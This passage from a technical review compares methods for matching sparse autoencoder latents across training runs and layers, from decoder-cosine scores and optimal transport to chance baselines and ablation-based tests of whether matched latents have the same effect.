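$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} |C_{i,\pi(i)}|.$$

In the example it is 0.866. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs of runs.

Papers on archetypal SAEs report a stability score that also uses the best one-to-one matching but keeps the signs of the cosines. Brzozowski and Chung write it as a distance, 1 minus the mean matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement. The distance in the example is 0.134.

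Very different sets of matches can have the same average similarity. If half the latents match at 1.0 and half at 0.3, the mean is 0.65, the same as if every latent matched at 0.65. But the share of latents above 0.7 is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. The first case is closer to what Paulo and Belrose observed, since their matched cosines fell into a high group and a low group. Song and colleagues break PW-MCC down by how often latents fire, because the average can be high even when rare latents match poorly.

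The share above a threshold avoids this problem, but it ignores how far each pair is from the threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.7, a cosine of 0.69 is a miss and 0.71 is a hit. This threshold is also fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 46°, at which roughly half of a direction's squared length is perpendicular to its partner. Nor is matching at this threshold transitive, because a latent in run A and a latent in run C can each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same latent in run B and still be at right angles to each other.

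Paulo and Belrose give examples from both sides of the 0.7 threshold. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, the machine-written explanations of both latents describe percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one explanation describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other describes punctuation marks. To show the contrast, they chose pairs above 0.7 in which both explanations scored well and pairs below it in which only the first did. Because the pairs were selected this way, they don't validate the threshold.

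Gerasimov and colleagues score individual latents instead of whole dictionaries. They take one run as the anchor and count how many of $N$ other runs contain a match for each of its latents:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ of run $k$, with run 0 as the anchor. This reappearance rate shows which latents recur, not just how many. Estimating it precisely takes many runs, because with only one other run it can only be 0 or 1. With the 95 other runs that Gerasimov and colleagues used, its standard error is at most about 0.05.

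Papers don't name these scores consistently. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), "MCC" is the correlation between the matched codes of two runs, and a separate score, DCS, compares decoder directions. The difference matters for MP-SAE, a variant whose encoder picks latents one after another. In one set of runs on Pythia-160M, MP-SAE matched TopK on directions (both scored 0.84) but scored lower on codes (0.51 against 0.78).

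### Encoder or decoder

Latents can also be matched by their encoder rows. Paulo and Belrose run the assignment twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Latents on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, while the others averaged 0.33, so requiring agreement mostly removes pairs that were already weak.

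Encoder weights seem to be less reliable than decoder weights for matching latents. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) found that encoder weights alone gave poor matches, while decoder weights alone did about as well as both together. One likely reason is that an encoder row has to detect its feature despite interference from overlapping features, so its best direction depends on the rest of the dictionary.

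Papers also differ on which latents to count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder row and its decoder direction is above 0.1, which filters out latents that collapsed during training. Such a filter can change the fraction of latents reported as shared. If 400 of 1,000 latents have a match and 200 of the rest are dead, the shared fraction is 40% with the dead latents and 50% without them.

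### Unequal widths and split features

When one dictionary is wider than the other, a one-to-one matching leaves some of the wider one's latents unmatched. Song and colleagues' general formula for PW-MCC averages over the matched pairs, one for each latent in the narrower dictionary. If every latent of a 16,384-wide SAE has an exact copy in a 65,536-wide one, the score is 1, even though 49,152 latents of the wider SAE are unmatched.

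This affects one of Song and colleagues' own comparisons, in which they trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 known directions. The learned dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true directions but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to excess width, which lets several latents match one true direction about equally well, so that different runs settle on different ones. They may well be right, but the first score covers only the 80 best pairs and the second covers all 160, so the spare latents would lower the second score in any case.

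One-to-one matching also handles split features badly. Suppose run A has a latent at 0° and run B has two narrower ones at 20° and −20°. Both have a cosine of 0.94 with the A latent, but only one can be matched to it. The other is matched to an unrelated latent or left unmatched. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A would map both to the A latent. It would do the same if run B had learned two near-copies of one feature, so to tell a split from a duplicate, we have to check which inputs activate each latent.

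The same issue comes up when researchers match latents to human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, with concepts that people marked in pictures. A rule that lets several latents share a concept scored higher than one-to-one matching for every type of SAE tested. Some advantage is expected, because a less restrictive rule can fit the labels more closely.

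Optimal transport is a more general way to allow shared partners. It replaces the permutation with a table of nonnegative weights $T_{ij}$, which specify how much of latent $i$ goes to latent $j$:

$$\max_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{M_A}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{M_B}.$$

Here $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the two widths. In the split example, the single A latent sends half its weight to each of the two B latents, for a score of 0.94. If the widths are equal, some permutation is always optimal, so this form of transport can't score higher than the Hungarian algorithm. Transport helps when the widths differ or when some latents should count for more than others.

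### Matching across layers

Balagansky and colleagues use assignment to compare layers of one model instead of training runs. Their method, SAE Match, is meant to show how a feature changes from layer to layer. They applied it to the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, which take the residual stream as input. Each layer adds to this vector, so neighbouring layers have similar activation vectors.

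SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest squared difference between the two sets of weights. Since

$$\|a_i - b_j\|^2 = \|a_i\|^2 + \|b_j\|^2 - 2\,a_i \cdot b_j$$

and the lengths add up to the same total under any permutation, this is the same as maximising the sum of dot products. The Hungarian algorithm therefore works here too.

Activation vectors grow from layer to layer, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the JumpReLU thresholds grow with them. They therefore multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold, divide the encoder row and bias by the same threshold, and set the threshold to 1. This step, which they call folding, leaves the SAE's output unchanged for the same reason that rescaling a ReLU latent does. Because the method doesn't then scale the directions to length 1, latents with high thresholds have more influence on the matching.

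To check the matches, they had a language model compare the Neuronpedia descriptions of paired latents. It rated almost no pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, but the number rose after layer 10, and folding improved the ratings. From layer 10 on, similarity to the starting layer faded gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. They also chained the permutations between neighbouring layers to link distant ones. This worked over short distances, but the results then diverged, as one would expect if small mismatches add up.

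Another test skipped a layer by encoding the activation vector at one layer, reordering the code to match the next layer's latents, and decoding it with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, the model lost little accuracy. This is weaker support for the matching than it seems, because reconstructing the earlier activation vector with its own SAE and passing it on worked about as well without any matching.

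Paulo and Belrose attribute these positive results to Gemma Scope's shared seed. Latents that start identical in two layers may stay similar for that reason alone.

As a baseline, Balagansky and colleagues matched latents by index and got large errors, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. If latents had stayed close to their shared starting points, latent 500 of one layer would still resemble latent 500 of the next, and matching by index would have worked. But a shared start could have made the two dictionaries more alike without preserving the numbering. Training SAEs for neighbouring layers from different seeds would be a more direct test.

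Brzozowski and Chung found a clearer case of the same problem. Archetypal SAEs start from the same cluster centres in every run, so the distance between two of their dictionaries is zero before training. It stayed near zero throughout training. A final score alone doesn't show whether two runs converged or never separated. Computing the score once before training guards against this mistake and takes little compute.

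### Matching by context

Decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare, because the layers represent information differently. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) instead compare the contexts in which latents fire. For each latent, they collect the tokens that activate it most strongly and weight each token by its share of the total activation. They represent the tokens by their activation vectors in one chosen layer, which puts latents from both layers in a common space.

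The distance between two latents is then the least costly way to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other:

$$W(i, j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\; c(z_p, z_q).$$

Here $c$ is the distance between two contexts, $z_p$ and $z_q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. Suppose one latent has 70% of its activation on "Paris" and 30% on "Lyon", and another has 70% on "Paris" and 30% on "Marseille". Only the 30% on "Lyon" has to move, and "Lyon" is close to "Marseille", so the latents are close even though they share only one context.

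Transport supplies only the distances. Each latent is then matched to its nearest neighbour, so two latents can still share a partner. Cao and colleagues prove that a match is correct if every estimated distance is within $\epsilon$ of its true value and the best candidate is closer than the second best by more than $2\epsilon$. The same reasoning applies to cosines. In the planar example, the cosine between $a_1$ and $b_1$ is only 0.040 higher than the cosine between $a_1$ and $b_2$, so errors of a little over 0.02 in each could reverse the choice.

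They tested the method on 100 sampled pairs per setting, using a language model to judge whether the captions of the two latents had similar meanings. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2, the model judged 58.6% of the method's pairs similar, compared with 17.2% for SAE Match. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% for the method and 55.6% for SAE Match. A method based on decoder cosines reached 66.2%, and the difference between that and 68.2% is within the margin of error.

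The caption test favours their method somewhat, because the captions describe the tokens that activate each latent, and the method matches latents using the same kind of evidence. When they instead replaced each latent with its partner and measured the language model's prediction loss, the three methods were nearly tied on the same Gemma layers, with losses between 2.7477 and 2.7479.

Contexts may help even within a single layer, where decoder directions can be compared directly. Cao and colleagues asked volunteers to rank matches between latents involved in adding two digits, such as one that fires whenever the first digit is 5. The volunteers preferred the context-based matches by a wide margin.

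### How similar random dictionaries look

A matched cosine means little until one knows what random directions would score. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and is close to normally distributed when $d$ is large. The largest of $F$ such values is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations above zero, so

$$\text{best random cosine} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

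For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, the size of GPT-2's activation vectors, this gives about 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 from a more exact calculation. The usual threshold of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so almost no random pair would pass it. In models of this size, chance therefore affects average scores much more than the share of latents above 0.7.

The formula is inaccurate in low dimensions. With 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, it gives 0.83, but the best absolute cosine is typically near 0.68. About 44% of random directions would have a "match" above 0.7.

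Song and colleagues use exactly this setting in one of their synthetic tests, generating data from 16 true directions in 8 dimensions. They measure how well SAEs recover these directions with the same formula as for PW-MCC. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard ReLU SAEs 0.63. The chance level for a one-to-one matching is lower than 0.68 because directions can't share partners, but it is still about 0.6 by a rough estimate. So 0.97 is strong evidence that the TopK SAEs found the true directions, while 0.63 is barely above chance.

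In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more accurate chance level for the mean maximum cosine and reports scores as multiples of it. The derived level matches simulations to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activation vectors, TopK SAEs eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. SAEs for one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

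These multiples can't be compared directly across models, because chance is about 0.30 in the small transformer and even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance there. A better scale is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance, $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$, where $s$ is the score and $s_0$ is the chance level. For the small transformer, this is about 0.61.

Two runs can match better than chance without having settled on the same features. Liu also tested resampling, which restarts latents that have stopped firing. With resampling, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 after 10 passes through the data. Stopping training there would have suggested excellent agreement, but the score then fell below its level without resampling.

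A baseline of uniformly random directions can also be too low. Trained directions tend to lie where the data vary most, and if they filled only 60% of the 768 dimensions, the formula's chance level would rise from 0.16 to about 0.21. For the uncentred cluster centres that Brzozowski and Chung measured, arbitrary pairs have an average cosine of 0.36. Scores based on activations need their own baseline. In the CLIP comparison with human labels, untrained SAEs scored higher as they got wider, because having more latents creates more chances of a spurious correlation.

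*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) makes such baselines a requirement, comparing each stability score with the result of the same score on random dictionaries. When SAEs trained on a limited compute budget, with stored activations, their reconstruction error could appear to have converged while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations and in functional tests lagged behind. (The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so this is one finding and not two.)

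The study also treats scores from different pairs of runs as dependent. Five seeds give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run can shift four of the ten scores. Error bars that treat the pairs as ten independent measurements will usually be too narrow.

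## Testing whether matched latents do the same thing

Matching by decoder direction pairs latents that add similar vectors to the reconstruction, but the encoder determines which inputs they add them on.

Suppose two ReLU SAEs without biases, from runs A and B, each have a latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$. The latent's encoder row is $(1, 0)$ in run A and $(1, -1)$ in run B. On the input $(1, 0)$, both latents have an activation of 1. On $(1, 1)$, the run A latent still has an activation of 1, but the run B latent is inactive because its pre-activation is $1 - 1 = 0$. The decoder cosine is 1, but ablating the run A latent changes the reconstructions of both inputs, while ablating the run B latent changes only the reconstruction of $(1, 0)$.

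The proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that such latents may never fire together uses a more extreme case, in which all the activation vectors lie along one direction and differ only in length. One latent fires for lengths up to 2 and the other fires for longer vectors. A single ReLU latent couldn't do what the first one does, which is to follow the length up to 2 and then switch off. So the proof shows that decoder cosines can't establish whether two latents do the same thing, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs contain such pairs.

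After matching, then, researchers still need to compare the latents' activations, their explanations, or what happens to the model when each latent is removed.

### Comparing activations and explanations

Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the activations of the two latents on token $t$. Their code cosine is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t z_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2}}.$$

In a ReLU SAE, it is 0 if the latents are never active on the same token and 1 if they always fire in fixed proportion. In the example above, it is 0.71.

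Computing $\rho$ requires running data through the model and both SAEs, whereas decoder cosines need only the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosines partly for this reason and partly because they capture a latent's effect on the reconstruction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which compares latents across layers, objects that decoder cosines don't measure whether two latents are active on the same tokens.

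*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues against comparing encoder rows when looking for redundant latents, because an encoder row works as a gate and only the decoder direction determines what the latent writes. That is reasonable for redundancy, but two latents that do the same thing must also activate on the same inputs. Comparing activations tests this more directly than comparing encoder rows, since two rows can differ along directions in which the data hardly vary and still produce nearly the same activations.

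Song and colleagues tested whether latents with similar directions also get similar explanations. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, generated an explanation for each latent, and had a language model rate the similarity of the paired explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.71 for pairs with cosines between 0.065 and 0.113, 4.12 for those between 0.336 and 0.580, and 8.28 for those above 0.580. Ratings clearly rise with cosine similarity, but each average comes from only 20 pairs. The top group also spans cosines from 0.58 to 1 and contains 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs, so the result doesn't show whether a pair at 0.7 is as likely to have similar explanations as a pair at 0.95.

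Explanations are also coarse, so two latents described as "percent signs" may fire on different percent signs, or with different strengths. Paulo and Belrose score an explanation by how well it separates 100 sequences that activate a latent from 100 that don't. The same test could also check whether an old explanation fits a latent from another run.

### Removing each latent and comparing the effects

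*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calls a cosine match a correlational finding, and a claim about what a latent does to the model requires an intervention. Li ran such a test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second of which learns from pairs of images and text. Both models split an image into patches and hold a vector, or token, for each patch at every layer.

Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to find each latent's match in the other four. This gave $5 \times 128 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ pairs per setting. For each pair, Li ablated the original latent on every token of the layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Ablating the match gave a change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two:

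$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where the sums cover all output tokens of 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. Identical effects give 0. A match that does nothing gives 1, and an effect of the same size at right angles to the original gives 2.

A pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$, which means the difference between the effects is at most half as large as the original effect. A match that produces the same effect at half the strength only just passes.

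| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE width | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

On 500 new images, almost the same numbers of pairs passed: 316, 1,045 and 1,783. The choice of bound affects the results more. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the shares to 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and raising it to 0.5 increases them to 16%, 46% and 75%.

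Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. But 41% of the pairs above that threshold failed in DINOv2's layer 6, as did 21% in SigLIP and 11% in the narrower SAEs for DINOv2's layer 11. So the usual threshold is too loose for deciding whether an ablation will transfer, at least in these models.

Li designed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2's layer 11 at width 6,144, where 41% of pairs passed. The other three settings each change one thing. Switching to SigLIP left the share at about 41%, halving the width raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 cut it to 12%. The number of active latents also changed, so width and layer may not be the direct causes.

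The controls suggest that the test rarely passes a pair by chance. In one, Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another, Li trained the second SAE on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real ones. One of 2,560 pairs passed for DINOv2's layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li did not run this control for layer 6. Li also shuffled the matches among trained latents, and none of the 1,536 pairs per setting passed.

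Li also ran the test on altered copies of each SAE. When Li reordered and rescaled a copy's latents without changing its output, every pair passed. When Li shuffled the encoder rows among the latents but left the decoder unchanged, none of the 640 pairs per setting passed, even though every decoder cosine was 1.

Li set the 0.25 bound and chose the random-decoder and Gaussian controls before scoring the three settings. The shuffled-match control came afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, although its result of zero leaves little room for selective reporting.

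The failures may have occurred because the wrong latents were matched, or because several latents in the second run together do what the original does. To check this, Li replaced each match with a sum of up to eight latents chosen to reproduce the original's contribution. This added at most five passing pairs in any setting. A weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE added 41, 47 and 62 passing pairs. Most of the failures therefore can't be fixed by choosing different latents or combining them.

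Ablation can understate a latent's role when several latents carry the same information, because removing one leaves the others in place. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers latents in both directions. Li preferred ablation because, unlike steering, it doesn't require choosing a strength. Steering can also go wrong when the matching ignores signs. An early version of the code for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* always steered the matched latent in the positive direction. On a test model whose match pointed the opposite way, the measured effect was exactly zero. The steering function now requires the sign as an input.

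Pooling inputs can also hide differences between matched latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how consistent a latent's effect is across contexts, since earlier work found that steering effects can vary and even reverse. Li's output error sums squared changes over all images, so a pair can pass because the two latents agree on the images with the largest effects, even if they differ on others.

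### The layer error

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE reads its input. This comparison, called the layer error, was another later addition to the study.

On token $t$, the original latent adds $z_t d$ and its match adds $z'_t d'$. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is $c$, so

$$\|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2 = z_t'^2 + z_t^2 - 2c\,z_t z'_t .$$

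Let $r = \sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2} \big/ \sqrt{\sum_t z_t^2}$ be the ratio of the two latents' overall activation sizes. Summing over tokens and dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$ turns the first term into $r^2$, the second into 1 and the third into $-2cr\rho$. The layer error is therefore

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

In the example at the start of this section, $c = 1$ and $\rho = r = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the error is $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. A direct count gives the same result, because the latents differ by 1 on one of the two inputs and the original's squared activations add up to 2.

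Two pairs with $r = 1$ and the same decoder cosine, $c = 0.95$, can differ in whether they pass a layer error bound of 0.25. The pair fails if $\rho = 0.90$, because the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.29$, but passes if $\rho = 0.95$, which lowers the error to $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.20$.

For given cosines, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents' activations are exactly proportional.

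The error also depends on which latent counts as the original. If the match has the same direction and pattern as the original but half the strength, the error is 0.25 and the pair passes. If the two latents are swapped, the match is twice as strong as the original, the error is 1, and the pair fails. The output error also depends on this choice, so an edit may transfer from run A to run B but not from B to A.

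### When a cheap rule is enough

Li compared the full test with two rules that take less compute. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li chose these thresholds using the fourth setting before scoring the other three. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

Both rules were right about nearly every pair, but the layer rule made fewer errors. Out of 2,560 pairs per setting, it was wrong on 34 for DINOv2's layer 6, 23 for SigLIP and 34 for DINOv2's layer 11, compared with 57, 66 and 86 for the cosine rule. On a second sample of latents, the layer rule made 32 to 38 errors per setting and the cosine rule made 58 to 63. The layer rule also made fewer errors when Li measured the effect on the single vector that represents the whole image, although both rules then made more errors than before.

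Much of the information is in the activations. With the decoder cosine set to 1, which removes the directions from the formula, and the threshold refitted, the layer rule made 33, 54 and 37 errors on the fresh images in the three settings. The full formula made 42, 27 and 28.

The cosine rule is probably enough to estimate how many pairs transfer. It predicted 255, 993 and 1,734 passes, slightly below the true numbers. Li had planned to show that the full test adds something to this rule by checking whether the test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more often than with the rule. The difference in agreement reached the required size in only one setting, by a single pair, and in none on the fresh images.

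When choosing a particular edit, accepting a bad pair is worse than rejecting a good one, because it lets through an edit with the wrong effect, while a rejection only wastes a match. The cosine rule accepted 4, 1 and 15 bad pairs, and the layer rule, tested on the fresh images, accepted 8, 18 and 11. These counts come from different images, but they suggest that the layer rule isn't safer for this purpose, despite its higher accuracy.

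The layer rule can also fail for a reason that more data won't fix. One pair in DINOv2's layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on 250 images that Li had not used before. The latents added similar vectors, but the later layers responded differently to the part those vectors didn't share.

Suvorikova and colleagues explain how this can happen. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map, the similarity between two latents' effects is $\rho$ multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the map. The map can shrink the part that the directions share and keep the rest. Take two latents with identical activations and directions proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their decoder cosine is 0.98 and their layer error is 0.04. If the later layers map $u$ to zero, the effects are exactly opposite and the output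 error is 4.

This is a worst case, and Li's results suggest that large disagreements are rare. Still, it makes sense to run the full test on any edit whose effect on the output matters. For DINOv2's layer 6, the full test takes about 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer rule once the model has run up to that layer. Running the full test only where the faster rules disagree would reduce the number of pairs tested to between 37 and 68 per setting, but 13 to 27 of the predictions for the untested pairs would still be wrong.

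All of these numbers come from ReLU SAEs trained on 4,000 images. The thresholds would need recalibrating for a language model or a TopK SAE.

### A graded criterion for split and absorbed features

Li's test gives each pair a pass or a fail. Suvorikova and colleagues instead measure how much of a latent's activity has a counterpart in the other run. They use optimal transport, but weight each latent by its energy, the mean of its squared activation, and base the cost of a pair on its code cosine. With energies scaled to add up to 1 in each SAE, giving weights $a_j$ and $b_k$, the transport plan is

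$$P = \arg\min_{P \ge 0}\; \sum_{j,k} 2(1 - \rho_{jk})\,P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b),$$

where row $j$ must add up to $a_j$ and column $k$ to $b_k$. The KL term penalises plans that depart from spreading every latent's energy across all partners in proportion to their weights. Their criterion is the share of latent $j$'s energy that goes to sufficiently similar partners:

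$$\iota_\delta(j) = \frac{1}{a_j}\sum_{k:\,2(1-\rho_{jk}) \le \delta} P_{jk}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, only partners with a code cosine of at least 0.9 count.

The result depends on which latent one starts from. In SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, two runs each have a latent whose top tokens are "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sends 98.75% of the energy of the first run's latent to the second run's latent, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent has a larger share of its SAE's energy, so the rest has to come from other latents in the first run.

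This approach handles splitting better than one-to-one matching. Suppose run A has one latent for numbers, and run B has one for years and another for all other numbers, all three with the same decoder direction. In an idealised model with only these latents, if years account for 80% of the number latent's energy, the plan sends that 80% to the year latent and the remaining 20% to the other.

The ablation criterion gives a different result. For a latent that takes over a share $s$ of the original's energy, $r$ and $\rho$ both equal $\sqrt{s}$, so the layer error is $1 - s$. The year latent has an error of 0.2 and passes, although ablating it misses all the numbers that aren't years. If the split is even, each latent has an error of 0.5 and neither passes. Ablating the two together would reproduce the original effect exactly, so the transport plan helps by showing which latents to combine.

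Absorption is a harder case, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a latent for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because a "lion" latent is active. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, run A has separate latents for the two features. In run B, the general latent is off on "lion", and a single latent adds both directions there.

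If the absorbed part makes up a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy, the plan sends $1 - \varphi$ to the general latent in run B and $\varphi$ to the "lion" latent as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. This is compatible with the ablation criterion. The layer error between the two general latents is $\varphi$, so the pair passes as long as $\varphi$ is at most a quarter.

But the plan also sends all of run A's "lion" latent to run B's. The two fire on exactly the same tokens, so their code cosine is 1 and their transport cost is 0, but ablating run B's latent also removes the "starts with L" direction. If the general feature was $\kappa$ times as strong as the specific one on those tokens, the layer error is $\kappa^2$, so equal strengths give an error of 1, well above the bound. Two latents can therefore match perfectly by their activations and fail the ablation test badly. Suvorikova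 and colleagues acknowledge that transport fractions alone don't establish equal effects on outputs.

The fractions also depend on the text used to measure them. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same SAEs on stories about animals and stories about families, the fractions differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. The KL term also makes every latent send some energy to every other, even when an SAE is compared with a copy of itself. This matters little when $\varepsilon$ is small, but at $\varepsilon = 0.60$, correcting for it reduced the measured difference between the topics by about 75%.

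### Which kind of sameness to use

Whether a label can be reused depends mainly on whether the two latents fire on the same inputs, since an explanation summarizes those inputs. In the absorption example, the "lion" label would transfer correctly even though the ablation would not. Li tried to measure whether labels transfer by naming latents after the objects they respond to, but more than nine in ten got no name. Among the few pairs in which both latents had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the ablation test and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This is too little data to rely on, but it fits the idea that a label can transfer when an edit doesn't. In practice, one can look for a high code cosine and then score the old explanation on the new latent.

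An ablation transfers only if the matched latents agree in direction, activations and strength, so the layer error is a suitable screen and the output test a suitable final check. Steering depends less on matching activations because it can add a direction whether or not the latent would have fired, so the decoder cosine matters more than the code cosine. But later layers can still respond differently to two similar directions, and Li did not test steering.

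Decoder cosines are the practical way to count reproducible features because they can be computed for whole dictionaries and many seeds. The threshold should depend on what the count is for. In Li's three settings, 20%, 52% and 79% of pairs had both cosines above 0.7, while 12%, 41% and 70% passed the ablation test. Of the sampled latents, 8%, 33% and 58% passed in all four other runs. Ranking latents by their lowest cosine across those runs selects the same ones, with at most three differences per SAE. Researchers with many seeds could therefore run a modest number of ablations to choose a threshold, then count the remaining latents from the weights.

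## How far independent runs agree once matched

In most published measurements, between 30% and 75% of the latents in a TopK SAE have a counterpart in a second run that differs only in its seed. The share can exceed 90% in small dictionaries, and one study found less than 10%. Some of this variation comes from how researchers count matches, and the rest comes from differences in the SAEs, such as width, sparsity and length of training.

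### From two runs to 96

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict rule, which checks encoder rows as well as decoder directions, two runs shared 42% of their features. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%.

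They then trained on Pythia with seven more seeds, making nine runs in total. The share of a run's latents with no counterpart in any other run fell from about 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, independently of the others, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have gone unmatched, so latents must differ a lot in how reproducible they are. The unmatched share also fell more and more slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. This suggests some latents would stay unmatched however many runs one trained.

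Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappeared across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The reappearance rates had a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0, with the rest spread thinly between them. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

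The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, which is also the average share of latents that match between two of these runs. The same 96 dictionaries therefore agree on about 75% of their features if a feature has to recur in one other run, but on 52% if it has to recur in nearly all of them.

Even the 75% is much higher than the 42% for Pythia. The GPT-2 SAEs are half as wide and were trained on a different model, but they were also matched under a looser rule that checks only decoder directions. Checking the encoder as well can greatly reduce the number of matches. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule.

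### Why 30% and 0.80 are compatible

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable, citing a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Their SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-160M, which had 16,384 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, averaged 0.82 over three seeds. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which had 65,536 latents, scored 0.79 with two seeds.

PW-MCC is an average cosine, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents matched. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report both an average cosine and the share of latents that matched for the same dictionaries. They trained three TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on each of four language models, and counted a latent as stable if both other runs contained a decoder match of at least 0.7.

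| Language model | SAE width | Mean best-match cosine | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 0.79 | 64% |
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 0.75 | 56% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 0.76 | 57% |

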